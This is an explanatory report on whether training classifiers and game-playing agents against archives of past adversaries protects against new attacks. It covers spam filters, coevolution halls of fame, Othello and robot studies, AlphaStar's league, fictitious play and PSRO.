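# Training classifiers against archives of past adversaries, and whether it protects against new attacks

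## What an archive of past adversaries is and what it can measure

A classifier is a program that sorts its inputs into classes, as a spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. An adversary is a person, program or procedure that alters inputs so that the classifier misses them. An archive of past adversaries stores those that have already attacked the classifier, or the attacks they produced. Developers train and test the next version of the classifier on this archive. Game-playing systems are trained in similar ways, either against a hall of fame, which holds the best opponents from earlier generations, or against a league, which is a population of frozen and still-learning agents.

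Developers want to know how the classifier will perform against new attackers, but testing it on the archive measures only its performance against attackers it has already faced, often many times. The gap between the two can be large, and a falling error rate on the archive does not by itself reveal it.

Spam is an example of how an archive of past adversaries grows. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes how simple statistical filters did well until spammers began inserting words typical of innocent mail and breaking up telltale words with stray punctuation. Developers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and the spammers moved on to others. Some learning methods can cope with data that drift over time, but they don't account for changes caused by the classifier itself, as when spammers rewrite messages because of what a filter catches.

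Suppose now that the developers keep everything. They train a first filter, and adversary 1 finds alterations that get spam past it. They store adversary 1, retrain, and test the new filter on what they have stored. Adversary 2 adapts to the new filter and goes into the archive in its turn. By round fifty the archive holds fifty adversaries. (If an adversary is a program, the developers can store the program itself, frozen, and have it write as much new spam as they like. If it is a person, they usually have only the old messages.)

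### Why keep old adversaries

Training on old adversaries can help because a filter retrained only on the latest attacks may become worse at detecting earlier ones, which researchers call forgetting. An attacker who notices can go back to an old trick. The drawback is that adversary 1 is badly out of date by round fifty, and training on it leaves less time for newer adversaries.

Two populations can keep improving against their current opponents without getting better at the game overall. Rock-paper-scissors allows this because its moves form a cycle, in which Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, simulated two populations of 20 players, each defined by its probabilities of playing the three moves. In each of 256 generations, every player played every member of the other population, and high scorers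 were more likely to reproduce, with small random changes. When the best players in one population came to favour Rock, the other population quickly evolved towards Paper, which then favoured Scissors in the first, and so on. After about 40 generations, both populations were back where they had started.

A spam filter can cycle in the same way. Spammers misspell the telltale words, so the developers retrain the filter on misspellings. Spammers then put the text inside images, and the developers retrain on images alone. The filter gradually loses what it learned about misspellings, so misspelling works again.

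Simione and Nolfi (2019) quote four possible outcomes of an arms race that Dawkins and Krebs listed in 1979: one side drives the other extinct, one side reaches an optimum and so keeps the other from reaching its own, both settle into a mutual local optimum, or the race cycles endlessly. Something close to forgetting also occurs in nature. National Geographic's *Mud time capsules show evolutionary arms race between host and parasite* describes bacteria that infect water fleas. As the bacteria adapted to the fleas' current defences, they lost some of their ability to infect earlier generations, and over time they became no better at infecting fleas.

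An archive makes it harder to keep cycling through the same strategies. If the pool of opponents includes Rock, Paper and Scissors players, a player who switches to Scissors to beat the Paper players immediately starts losing to the Rock players. Likewise, if the developers test each new filter on everything in the archive, a filter that has lost the ability to catch misspellings will do worse on adversary 1.

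### The archive evasion rate

The evasion rate of an adversary is the share of its malicious messages that the filter passes as harmless. Write e(t, i) for the evasion rate of adversary i against the filter of round t. The archive evasion rate is the plain average over every adversary so far:

E(t) = (1/t) × [e(t, 1) + e(t, 2) + … + e(t, t)]

The filter in round t has trained on adversaries 1 to t − 1, and adversary t has adapted to that filter, so the last term belongs to an attacker the filter has not yet trained on.

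Beside this average stands the evasion rate of the worst possible adversary:

W(t) = the maximum of e(t, a) over every adversary a that could attack

"Could" needs a limit, because a spammer free to change anything can get through by sending a harmless letter. Dalvi and colleagues set the limit by cost. In their model, each change to a message has a cost to the adversary and evasion brings a fixed gain, so the adversary alters a message only if the lowest-cost alteration that gets it through costs less than the gain. They assumed that the adversary had complete knowledge of the filter, which was naive Bayes, a simple type that adds up the evidence from each feature of a message separately. Under those conditions, they could compute the lowest-cost alteration to any precision they liked. This is usually infeasible for a large neural network, so testers use the strongest attack they can manage,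 which gives a lower bound on W(t).

E(t) can't exceed W(t), because an average can't exceed a maximum taken over a wider set. But a low E(t) doesn't limit how high W(t) can be. Suppose an archive contains three players, who always play Rock, Paper and Scissors respectively. Someone who always plays Rock will draw with the first, lose to the second and beat the third. Someone who plays each move a third of the time has the same record on average, so E(t) is the same for both. A new opponent who has studied them both will play Paper, and will beat the Rock player every time but the balanced player only a third of the time.

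The average has another weakness, which is a matter of arithmetic. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the newest adversary always evades the filter 60% of the time and every older one, now that the filter has trained on it, 5% of the time. Then, in percent,

E(t) = (60 + 5(t − 1)) / t = 5 + 55/t

The average share of spam that gets through is 32.5% with two adversaries in the archive, 10.5% with ten, and 6.1% with fifty. Every new attacker still gets 60% of its spam through, although a chart of the average would make the filter look increasingly safe. The average falls because it includes only one new attacker at a time, while each round adds another old one that gets just 5% through.

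The archive rate can fall even if the filter is getting worse against new adversaries. If every attack by the newest adversary at round fifty succeeded, E(50) would be (100 + 49 × 5) / 50, or 6.9%, still well below the 10.5% of round ten. Real improvement also has little effect on the archive rate, which would fall only from 6.1% to 5.5% if the newest adversary's success rate at round fifty dropped from 60% to 30%.

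The same weight of 1/t appears in training if the developers draw opponents evenly from the archive. Each newcomer is a smaller proportional addition than the one before, so the pool of opponents slowly becomes a fixed test. Miconi (2007) called this "ossification" in *The Road to Everywhere*, a doctoral thesis on artificial evolution. Miconi and Channon add in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm* that selection then becomes tailored to the history of one run, which may reduce generality.

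Developers can easily avoid this problem, at least in their reporting, by giving the newest adversary's rate separately or by giving the highest rate in the archive, which stays at 60% throughout the invented example.

### Four degrees of novelty

Claims that a filter holds up against "new attacks" can mean quite different things. It helps to separate four.

1. A new message from an archived adversary. The text is new and the tricks are old. A good result shows that the filter has learned the adversary's habits and has not just memorised its messages.
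2. A new adversary of a known family. Another spammer also breaks up words with punctuation, say, but picks different words and different marks.
3. A held-out attack family. The developers leave a whole kind of attack out of training, such as every message that hides its text in an image, and use it only for testing.
4. A fresh attacker. Someone builds or optimises an attack against the finished filter, after its training has ended.

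In a large archive, nearly all the terms of E(t) measure at best the first and least novel item on this list, which is how the filter handles new messages from archived adversaries. The terms for adversaries 1 to t − 1 measure this only if the test messages are new. If the developers reuse stored messages from the training data, those terms measure how the filter handles messages it was trained on. Only the last term, e(t, t), tests the filter against a new adversary, and its weight is 1/t. If the developers compute the average after retraining on adversary t, none of the terms tests the filter against a new adversary.

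A held-out family and a fresh attacker test different things. The held-out family is unfamiliar to the filter, but nobody designed it to evade this filter in particular. A fresh attacker may use familiar tricks and still get through, because it can try variants until one works. The list is therefore not strictly ordered by difficulty. A fresh attacker with ten tries may evade the filter less often than a sufficiently unusual held-out family, while the same attacker with ten thousand tries may evade it far more often. A fresh attacker's evasion rate means little unless it is reported with the attacker's effort and what it knew about the filter.

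The word "family" can also be defined broadly or narrowly. If developers define families narrowly, a filter can do well on a held-out family after training on a closely related one with a different name.

### Local, historical and general progress

The same difficulty had come up earlier in research on coevolution, in which two populations evolve in response to each other. Researchers wanted to say that later generations were better than earlier ones, but it was not clear what "better" meant. In Miconi's example, individual A beats every opponent except Z, and Z loses to every opponent except A. Z beats A in a direct match, but hardly anyone would want an algorithm that ended up with Z. Comparing two individuals requires a common set of opponents and a criterion for combining the results, such as the average score.

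Different sets of opponents give different kinds of progress. In terms of filters:

- Local progress: the new filter does better than its predecessor against current adversaries.
- Historical progress: the new filter does better than its predecessor against all the adversaries met so far.
- General progress, which Miconi calls global: the new filter does better than its predecessor against all possible adversaries, including those nobody has met.

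An archive keeps old opponents among the current ones, which mechanically ties historical progress to local progress. Nothing can enforce general progress in the same way, because that would require knowledge of unknown opponents, which, as Miconi says, is absurd.

Each comparison tests an old filter and a new one against the same adversaries. The archive evasion rate doesn't, because E(10) averages over ten adversaries and E(50) over fifty. A fall from E(10) to E(50) therefore isn't a clean measure even of progress against past adversaries. In the invented example, the first ten adversaries would average a 10.5% evasion rate against the filter from round ten and 5% against the filter from round fifty. The later filter is better against those ten adversaries but no better against new ones.

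Miconi (2009), in *Why Coevolution Doesn't "Work"*, says that inferring global progress from historical progress amounts to using the training set as a test set, and finds this error common in the standard methods for analysing coevolution. With classifiers, the error is easier to make by accident with adversaries than with individual messages, because the test messages may be new even when the classifier has already trained against the adversary that produced them.

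The thesis gives more weight to large differences in archive score. If the first champion of a run beats none of the opponents in the record and the last champion beats them all, it is reasonable, though not logically necessary, to suppose that the last one is better in general. Smaller differences may carry no information. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025) makes a decent argument that archives help with generalisation, since having to beat a growing number of old opponents should encourage strategies that also work on new ones. The study compared four training methods on simulated predator and prey robots. All four led to general progress in the long run, although the three that used archives also went through phases of decline. So training against an archive can help against new opponents, but the archive score is not a good measure of whether it has.

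### Reading a table of every filter against every adversary

Testing every stage of the defender against every stage of the attacker shows more. Here are the first five rounds of the invented example, with evasion rates in percent. The example now also assumes that the filter does no better against later adversaries than against the current one.

| | Adversary 1 | Adversary 2 | Adversary 3 | Adversary 4 | Adversary 5 | E(t) |
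|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Filter 2 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 32.5 |
| Filter 3 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 23.3 |
| Filter 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 60 | 18.8 |
| Filter 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 60 | 16.0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right shows each filter against the adversary from its own round. Entries to the left of the diagonal are for the archive, and entries to the right are for adversaries from later rounds. E(t) is the average of a row up to and including the diagonal. Each column shows one adversary against successive filters, and a number that drops and later climbs back indicates forgetting. If the filters were improving in general, the numbers to the right of the diagonal would shrink from one row to the next. Here they stay at 60, while the last column of the table improves every round.

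Coevolution researchers draw such tables as grids of shaded cells, often with hundreds of generations on each side. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon condensed 500 generations into a 50-by-50 grid by sampling the champions, which cut the number of matches by a factor of 100. Their creatures competed for control of a cube. In one run, the eleventh sampled champion of the second population could beat every champion from the first population, including later ones. A successor that scored even better against the current opponent replaced it, then lost to a counter-strategy that the discarded champion would have beaten. The selection procedure compared candidates only on the current opponent, so it could not detect the loss of this broader ability.

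Regular cycling should appear in such a grid as bands parallel to the diagonal, because a defender handles attackers from a few rounds back, fails on somewhat earlier ones, and handles still earlier ones again. Cartlidge and Bullock looked at 22 published plots of current players against ancestral opponents and found regular banding in none of them. Eight showed smooth progress, four showed no progress, and ten showed an irregular patchwork like tartan. Their own simulations produced tartan both from irregular cycling and from random drift, so you can't tell from the pattern alone which of the two happened.

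Results against later adversaries, on the right-hand side of the table, also need careful interpretation. Later adversaries usually descend from earlier ones, so they are not independent of what the filter trained on. They were also not aimed at the earlier filters. Adversary 5 adapted to filter 5, so its success against filter 2 measures only how well its tricks transfer. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* treats results against future opponents as an indication of general progress, but prefers opponents from separate runs, which have had no contact with the defender. For a spam filter, this would mean testing it against the archive of another team that had started from scratch.

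Testing champions against opponents from another run reveals differences that tests within a single run miss. Miconi and Channon pitted their champions against populations from another run, including several champions that had beaten every opponent from their own. Two of these came close to the maximum of 150 victories, while others did much worse.

Even this is an average over opponents that nobody optimised to beat the finished player. In *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, one champion predator robot from the best of the four methods was effective against prey in general, but one prey made it spin harmlessly on the spot by moving back and forth. That counts as only one bad result in a test against forty prey, but a spammer who found a similar weakness in a filter could use it for every message.

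## The hall of fame in evolved game players

The hall of fame comes from evolutionary computation, in which programmers score a population of candidate programs, copy the best ones with small random changes, and repeat. To score game players, they need opponents. Many games have no strong expert program, and a player that trains against a single expert may learn to beat that expert and little else. Programmers can instead have the evolving players compete with one another. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* lists several ways to pair them: a new player can meet all the others, several of them, the previous best or another newcomer, or they can all enter a knockout tournament. The paper counts it as an advantage that every test is different, since this leaves no fixed expert to overfit. Players can still overfit to one another, though, as the populations cycling through rock, paper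 and scissors did.

Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, traces the approach to W. Daniel Hillis. In 1990 Hillis tried to evolve good sorting networks, which put a list in order through a fixed sequence of comparisons. His early attempts got stuck on mediocre networks, so he made the test lists evolve too. He scored each network by how many lists it sorted correctly, and each list by how many networks failed on it. He called the networks hosts and the lists parasites, and their relationship is close to that of a spam filter and its spammers. Casas fairly complains that Hillis published hardly any measurements, so it is hard to judge how much the evolving lists helped.

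### Three devices for choosing opponents

In *Methods for Competitive Co-Evolution* (1995) and a longer 1997 paper, Rosin and Belew developed better ways to choose and score opponents. They tested them on three-dimensional tic-tac-toe and Nim, a game in which two players take turns removing objects from heaps. They called a player whose fitness they were measuring a "host" and a player they measured it against a "parasite". According to course slides by Hester, they stopped when a player reached perfect play. Mathematicians have long known the perfect strategy for Nim, so researchers can compare an evolved player with it directly and don't have to guess from past opponents how the player will do against new ones. Developers of spam filters have no known perfect strategy to compare their filters with.

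In competitive fitness sharing, each parasite is worth a fixed number of points, split equally among the hosts that beat it. In an invented example, nine of ten hosts beat the same five parasites and lose to a sixth, while the tenth host loses to those five but beats the sixth. If every win counts for one point, the nine hosts score 5 each and the tenth scores 1, so the tenth will probably leave no offspring and its unusual skill will disappear. With sharing, each of the nine gets 5 × 1/9, or about 0.56, while the tenth gets a full point. Casas explains that the purpose is to make it less likely that some parasite remains unbeaten.

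Shared sampling reduces the number of games. A hundred hosts playing a hundred parasites play 10,000 games per generation, and a sample of ten parasites would cut that to 1,000. But the ten highest scorers might all win in the same way. To get a sample with different strengths, Rosin and Belew started with the player that had defeated the most opponents in the previous generation. They then added players that could beat the opponents this first one had lost to, until the sample was large enough.

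Because a population has a limited size, a strong parasite can die out, and later hosts are then no longer selected for their defence against it. To preserve such defences, Rosin and Belew saved the best parasite of each generation in a hall of fame and tested hosts against the saved parasites as well as the current ones. Casas compares this to elitism, the common practice of copying the best individual unchanged into the next generation. The hall of fame, however, maintains the quality of the tests rather than that of the players.

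The three devices solve different problems, and only the hall of fame requires an archive. Fitness sharing and shared sampling preserve variety among the current players and opponents. A developer who stores every old spammer but scores filters by a plain average is using the hall of fame without the other two. The only filter that can catch some rare trick may then lose out to filters that catch the common ones slightly better.

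Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved predator and prey robots in 1998, raised an early objection. Casas reports that they agreed that keeping ancestors reduces cycling, but worried that a growing hall of fame would put less and less pressure on players to deal with their current enemies. Miconi later called this same concern ossification.

Sources also disagree about whether an archive helps when one side gets too far ahead. *Caring versus Sharing* calls this disengagement: if one population beats every opponent, all its members get the same score, selection can't favor any of them, and both populations drift. Players that were close to optimal are then likely to get worse. The paper treats fitness sharing and the hall of fame as remedies for other problems of coevolution, and says that few such methods address disengagement. Casas thinks that an archive does help. That probably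 depends on what is in the archive. If the current hosts still lose to some old parasites, those games distinguish better hosts from worse ones. Once the hosts also beat everything in the archive, it gives them no further guidance. The same is true for a filter that catches every archived attack, even if new attackers can still get through.

### What theory guarantees

Later researchers who tried to prove that archives produce progress first had to define a good player. In *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling*, Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues (2013) point out that "the best strategy" could mean the one with the highest average result against all possible opponents, or the one with the smallest worst-case loss. The field calls such a definition a solution concept. For filters, W(t) corresponds to the worst case, while E(t) is at best an estimate of the average from a non-random sample.

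Some researchers treat each opponent as a separate goal instead of averaging across opponents. A player is Pareto-optimal if no other player does better against one opponent without doing worse against another. Jason Noble and Richard Watson evolved poker players using this principle in 2001. According to Casas, they also added a few unchanging hand-written strategies as a standard for measuring progress.

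For several solution concepts, some archive methods provably improve without slipping back, if sufficiently diverse new opponents keep arriving. Jaśkowski and colleagues add that such guarantees usually require an archive of unlimited size. Edwin de Jong's MaxSolve, an archive method designed to maximise the average result, has a version with an unlimited archive and a guarantee. A second version limits the archive, which makes the method practical but removes the guarantee.

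The condition about new opponents is harder to meet than the one about storage. Suppose a game has a hundred possible opponents and the archive keeps every opponent submitted. Once all hundred are in the archive, a player's archive score is its score against every possible opponent, so a rule that replaces the champion only with a higher-scoring player can never lower the champion's overall score. If the process that generates opponents only ever produces thirty of them, the same rule still works for those thirty, and the champion may eventually beat them all. But it could lose to the other seventy, and no method of storing or sampling the thirty would reveal this.

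So, given the proof, the difficulty lies in the source of opponents rather than in the archive. In coevolution, the source is the other population, which may be cycling or drifting. For spam filters, it is whichever spammers happened to attack, or a program that imitates them.

*CoEAs on impartial combinatorial games* proves an upper limit on how many simulated games one coevolutionary algorithm needs to find, with high probability, an optimal strategy for any game in a class that includes Nim. For many of these games, the limit grows at a manageable rate with the number of positions. However, the result depends on a complete set of rules, which spam filtering lacks because nobody can list every move open to a spammer.

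### Random opponents in Othello

One simple way to supply opponents is to generate them at random. An earlier study found that Othello players evolved against random opponents did better than players evolved against one another. This was surprising, because coevolution is supposed to provide harder opponents as the players improve. Jaśkowski and colleagues tried to find out why random opponents worked better.

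Othello is a game on an eight-by-eight board in which players capture pieces by enclosing them in a line, and the player with more pieces at the end wins. Each player in the experiment was a list of 64 weights, one for each square. Its value for a board b was

f(b) = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₆₄b₆₄

where bᵢ is +1 for a black piece on square i, −1 for a white piece and 0 for an empty square. Black made whichever move led to the highest value and White whichever led to the lowest. Neither looked more than one move ahead. A random player was simply a list of weights drawn evenly between −10 and 10.

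The study compared five training methods. One used only random opponents, with a new set in every generation. Two used coevolution within a single population, one with random opponents added and one without. The other two kept a separate population of opponents, again with and without random ones. An opponent in that population earned points for telling players apart, by beating one and losing to another, and shared those points with any other opponent that made the same distinction. This is Rosin and Belew's fitness sharing applied to the opponents.

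The researchers ran each method 120 times. Each run lasted 200 generations of 5,000 games, a million games in all. The final players each played 50,000 games against new random players, and then the players from each method met those from every other method in a tournament. Scores in both columns are percentages of the available points.

| Opponents in training | Against random players | Tournament |
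|---|---|---|
| 50 random players | 86.5 | 47.7 |
| Own population | 80.3 | 50.0 |
| 25 from own population, 25 random | 83.6 | 54.9 |
| 50 from a separate population | 80.0 | 46.2 |
| 25 from a separate population, 25 random | 86.4 | 51.3 |

Against random players, training on random opponents beat both forms of plain coevolution by about six points. Adding random opponents to coevolution closed all of that gap for the two-population method and about half of it for the one-population method.

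This test favours random training because its opponents, though new, come from the same distribution as the training opponents. Jaśkowski and colleagues similarly note that random training directly targets the average result against random players, so its good score on that measure is unsurprising.

The ranking was different in the tournament. Players trained only on random opponents came fourth out of five, behind even plain coevolution in one population. The one-population method with random opponents added came first, though it had come only third on the other test.

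To see where the difference came from, the researchers generated 500,000 random players, rated each by its results in 2,000 games, and tested the evolved players against groups of similar strength. Players trained on random opponents did very well against the weaker groups, scoring about 90% against opponents rated at 40%. Their results fell more quickly as the opposition got stronger, and at a rating of about 68%, the one-population method with random opponents caught up with them. Such strong opponents are rare in a random draw, so this weakness hardly affected the average. None of the random players reached a rating of 80%, which is roughly what even the weakest of the five methods averaged.

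A filter developer who tests against randomly varied spam could make the same mistake. Most of the variations would be poor attacks, so the filter's average result would be a poor measure of how it handles the few good ones. Spammers don't choose their tricks at random, so the tournament is the more relevant test. It is still a fairly gentle one, because its players had evolved to be strong in general and nobody had trained them to beat a particular finished opponent.

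None of the five methods kept an archive, so the study can't show whether a hall of fame would have done as well as random opponents. It does show that players can gain from opponents much weaker than themselves, which the researchers found puzzling. They speculate that random opponents prevent forgetting. If so, random opponents provide some of the benefit of an archive without any storage.

### Four ways to pick ten opponents

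*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* tested archives directly, with simulated predator and prey robots in a walled arena three metres square. The predator scored between 0 and 1, with a higher score for catching the prey sooner, and the prey scored 1 minus the predator's score. In each generation, each of four methods made 40 slightly altered copies of a parent robot, tested them against ten opponents, and adjusted the parent towards the copies that scored better. The methods differed mainly in how they picked the opponents.

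The Archive method is the plain hall of fame. It stores the best robot of each generation and draws ten opponents from the store uniformly at random.

MaxSolve* adapts de Jong's method and limits the archive to 25,000 robots. When the archive is full, the method deletes a robot if another archived robot does at least as well against opponents from every period of the run. The aim is to spend less time on poor opponents. The limit is high because the researchers found that relatively large archives worked best.

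Archive* separately evolves ten populations of predators and ten of prey, with one shared archive for each side. The populations can develop different styles of play, so the archives should contain more varied opponents.

Generalist maintains 80 predators and 80 prey instead of an archive. Every 20 generations, it copies ten randomly selected robots from one side and picks the ten opponents that do best against them. The copies train against those ten opponents for 20 generations. Generalist then tests them against all 80 opponents, including the 70 not used in that round of training. A copy that has improved only against its ten training opponents is likely to fail this test and be discarded. Copies that do better overall replace the worst existing robots.

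This last step resembles the use of a validation set in machine learning, which is data that developers hold back from training to check whether a model has learned something general. The check is imperfect because the 70 opponents influence which robots survive and may serve as training opponents in a later round. But it does test each time whether the robots have learned something general, which the three archive methods never do.

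The researchers ran each method ten times, with 75 billion simulation steps per run. This total included the steps Generalist spent on its extra tests, so its results don't come from additional computing. They measured general progress in two ways. Within each run, they tested robots from the start and ten later points against opponents from all eleven points, including future ones. They also took the best predator and the best prey from the end of every run, 40 of each, and had every predator chase every prey. Each champion had had no contact with the runs that produced 39 of its 40 opponents. The average scores were as follows.

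| Method | Champion predators | Champion prey |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| MaxSolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 |

Generalist was significantly better than each of the other methods, for both predators and prey. Two of its predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. But individual results varied widely, with standard deviations around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

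Only Generalist avoided periods of decline, and the archive methods did not fully protect against past opponents. If both sides had improved steadily, the final robots would have found older opponents progressively easier. For Archive and MaxSolve*, this held over only the last four of the ten periods, and for Archive* over the last three for predators and five for prey. Among opponents from earlier periods, older ones were not reliably easier, even though Archive had kept all its old champions available for training.

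One likely reason is that each generation trains against so little of the archive. With ten random draws from an archive of 25,000 robots, each robot has a 0.04% chance of being an opponent in a given generation. On average, half the draws go to robots from the first half of the run, as Nolfi and Floreano feared. A change that helps against the ten robots drawn in one generation may hurt performance against thousands of others, and the method does not check for this.

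The results also support the theoretical point about supply, since adding new sources of opponents helped more than pruning the archive. Archive* stores opponents and draws them at random just as Archive does, but its opponents come from ten separate lines of descent instead of one. That change raised the predators' average from 0.282 to 0.415, whereas MaxSolve*, which prunes an archive from a single line, was not significantly better than Archive.

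It's harder to say how much of Generalist's lead comes from testing against the other 70 opponents, because Generalist also maintains 80 robots on each side, compared with ten for Archive* and one for Archive, so it has more varied opponents to begin with. The researchers didn't run a version of Generalist with all 80 robots but without the final test, which they would have needed to separate the two effects.

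## AlphaStar's league of past opponents

A hall of fame can only store the opponents that a training run happens to produce. The AI company DeepMind tried to get better opponents for the video game StarCraft II by training some agents solely to find weaknesses in others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the resulting system, AlphaStar, which reached the highest league of human players.

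In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only what their own units can see. There are about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and a ten-minute game takes thousands of actions. The game also has cycles, and DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the types of unit to rock, paper and scissors.

DeepMind first trained neural networks to imitate human players, using 971,000 recorded games. It then improved them by reinforcement learning, in which a program plays many games and adjusts itself towards the choices that led to wins. What the program learns depends heavily on its opponents.

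### Main agents and exploiters

Twelve agents learned at the same time. Each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg, which have different units) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All twelve started from the imitation networks. From time to time the system saved a frozen copy of a learner for the others to play against. The league gained almost 900 of these copies over 44 days.

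The main agents were the ones DeepMind wanted to end up with, and it never restarted their training. They played 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The other 15% were against earlier main agents they could no longer beat and past main exploiters.

A main exploiter trained only against main agents. Once it beat all three in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, whichever came first, the system saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation network. A new exploiter that loses nearly every game learns little, so one with a win rate below 20% could also practise on earlier versions of the main agents.

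League exploiters trained against all past players to find strategies that no player in the league could beat. The system saved them under a similar rule and then reset them a quarter of the time. Main exploiters did not target them, so their strategies could still be easy to beat.

DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help someone practise. Such a friend only needs to expose that player's flaws, not beat everyone. For a spam filter, the equivalent would be hiring people to attack the current filter, archiving what they find, and then starting again with a new team. A main exploiter is close to what this report calls a fresh attacker, except that the main agent goes on to train against it.

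### Sampling the opponents that still win

The simplest way to use the saved players is to draw them evenly, as the plain hall of fame does. In reinforcement learning this is fictitious self-play. Vinyals and colleagues found that it wasted many games on players that the learner already beat almost every time. They replaced it with prioritised fictitious self-play, which draws opponent B with probability

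P(B) = f(w_B) / [the sum of f(w_C) over every candidate C]

where w_B is the learner's estimated chance of beating B. The default weighting is f(w) = (1 − w)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for a larger p. An alternative, f(w) = w(1 − w), favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. Main exploiters used it, as did main agents that were struggling.

Here are both weightings for five invented opponents, with p = 2. All the numbers are percentages.

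| Learner's win rate | Even draw | Hardest first | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 20 | 1 | 14 |
| 80 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 50 | 20 | 27 | 38 |
| 20 | 20 | 68 | 24 |

In the invented spam filter example from earlier, the newest adversary at round fifty evaded the filter 60% of the time, and the 49 older ones each evaded it 5% of the time. Sampling all fifty evenly would give the newest adversary 2% of the training. Prioritised sampling with the default weighting would give it 20% with p = 1 and 75% with p = 2. If an old trick started working again, its share would rise too, so the filter would get more practice on what it had forgotten.

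Vinyals and colleagues describe the default weighting as a smooth approximation to maximising the learner's worst result in the league, whereas drawing opponents evenly maximises its average result. For a filter, the default weighting means training to reduce the highest evasion rate in the archive instead of E(t). But the strongest adversary in the archive may be much weaker than the strongest one outside it.

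### What each part of the league added

The researchers tested the parts separately in a simplified setup with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. They rated the agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player and a program that never acts is rated 0. They also checked for forgetting by recording each agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

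| Opponents in training | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, drawn evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

An agent's record against its own past versions was a poor predictor of its strength against the test opponents. Agents that trained only against past versions of themselves, sampled evenly, forgot little but were the weakest of the four groups. Those that trained only against their current version forgot the most, yet scored within 21 points of the strongest group. The ranking might change with more training, since agents may learn more slowly from games against old versions.

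Adding exploiters raised the rating by more than the 130 points gained from prioritising among past versions. Adding main exploiters to the best of these four methods raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. However, the test opponents included 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run, which may have favoured agents that had already met exploiters in training.

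For a cleaner test, the researchers picked 17 distinctive human strategies, such as attacking early with flying units, and trained an agent to follow each one. These agents were never in the league. AlphaStar's main agents did better against them as the full training run went on, which is evidence that their progress carried over to opponents outside the archive. But the 17 agents came from a similar training process that also relied on human games, and nobody had trained them to beat the finished AlphaStar.

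The main exploiters' ratings fell during the run, which the researchers take as another sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. This evidence is less direct because the ratings came from games against the entire league, not just the main agents that the exploiters had trained to beat.

### Human opponents

DeepMind then had AlphaStar play strangers on Battle.net, the game's official online server. In the final test it played 30 games with each race, winning 25 as Protoss and 18 each as Terran and Zerg. Its ratings put it above 99.8% of ranked players.

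These people were outside the league, but their style of play wasn't new to AlphaStar. The imitation networks alone had ranked above 84% of players. Reinforcement learning also penalized AlphaStar for departing from the imitation network and rewarded the main agents for following strategies sampled from human games. In the simplified version, agents with no human data reached a rating of only 149, compared with 1,540 for agents that used all of it. We therefore can't tell from the Battle.net results how well a league would prepare an agent for opponents whose habits were absent from its training data.

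The human players also had little chance to study AlphaStar, because it played under anonymous accounts. DeepMind stopped a midpoint test early because the anonymity had failed after 50 games, and it spread the final test over several accounts, partly to avoid identification. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that tests under these conditions don't directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to repeated play, which attackers later used to find ways to beat the Go program KataGo. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional StarCraft II player quoted by DeepMind, said he could "still spot some of the system's weaknesses". A preliminary version had beaten him 5–0 in December 2018, but he then won a game against a prototype with a more restricted view of the map. Because the prototype was a different program, it's unclear how much his experience helped him win.

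### Fictitious play

The league extends fictitious play, which G. W. Brown described in 1951. In this method, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of all the opponent's past moves.

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player trains this way against its own record, which starts with a single Rock. The best response is Paper. Against a record of half Rock and half Paper, Paper is still best, because it wins half the time and draws the other half. Once the record contains enough Paper, Scissors becomes best, and later Rock. The player keeps switching moves, but each move's share of the record approaches a third.

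That even mixture is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Vinyals and colleagues cite the result that in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the mixture in fictitious play converges to an equilibrium. This result applies to the mixture of all past strategies, so the latest strategy on its own may be as easy to beat as ever. For example, a player who has just switched to Scissors still loses to Rock.

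Developers of a spam filter normally deploy only the latest version. To follow the theory, they would have to choose at random among all their versions for each message. AlphaStar also departs from the theory by sampling its past opponents unevenly.

### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past strategy the same weight, including bad ones. Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead calculates how much weight each deserves. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an oracle here is a procedure that finds a best response. Jiang (2026), in *UC-PSRO*, describes the loop:

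1. Play every strategy in one side's population against every strategy in the other's, and record the average results in a table.
2. Solve this table as a small game, to find an equilibrium mixture for each side.
3. Train a new best response to each mixture.
4. Add the new strategies to the populations and repeat.

Suppose both populations in rock-paper-scissors start with only Rock. The best response is Paper, so each side adds it. With Rock and Paper available, the equilibrium is to always play Paper, because Paper beats Rock. The best response to Paper is Scissors, and once both sides have added that, the equilibrium is to play each move a third of the time. No response gains anything against this mixture, so the process can stop.

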